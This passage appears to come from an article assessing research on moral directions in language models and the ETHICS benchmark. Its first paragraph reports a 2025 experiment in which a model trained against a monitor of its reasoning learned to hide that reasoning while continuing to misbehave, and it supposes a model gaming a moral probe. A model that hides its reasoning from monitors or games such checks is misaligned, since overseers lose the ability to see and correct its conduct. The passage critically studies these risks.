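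Using a moral direction as a training target could also backfire. Resolution warns that developers who control a thousand known dimensions may push bad behavior into others. It cites a 2025 experiment in which training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning taught it to hide that reasoning without stopping the misconduct. A model rewarded for high scores on a moral probe might learn to produce activations that score well while its choices depend on something else.

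The labels limit what these results can show about human values. Freire and colleagues found that one component predicts which ETHICS scenario is more pleasant for one person, and they acknowledge that this gives a limited view of ethics. A model could agree with every such label and still be wrong about promises, punishment or the interests of people not mentioned in the scenario. Critics object that fitting labels from a simplified moral theory reveals little about what people value.

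The benchmark's restriction to clear cases further weakens the argument that human values are simple to learn. If human values are complex, much of the complexity would be in the cases the benchmark leaves out.
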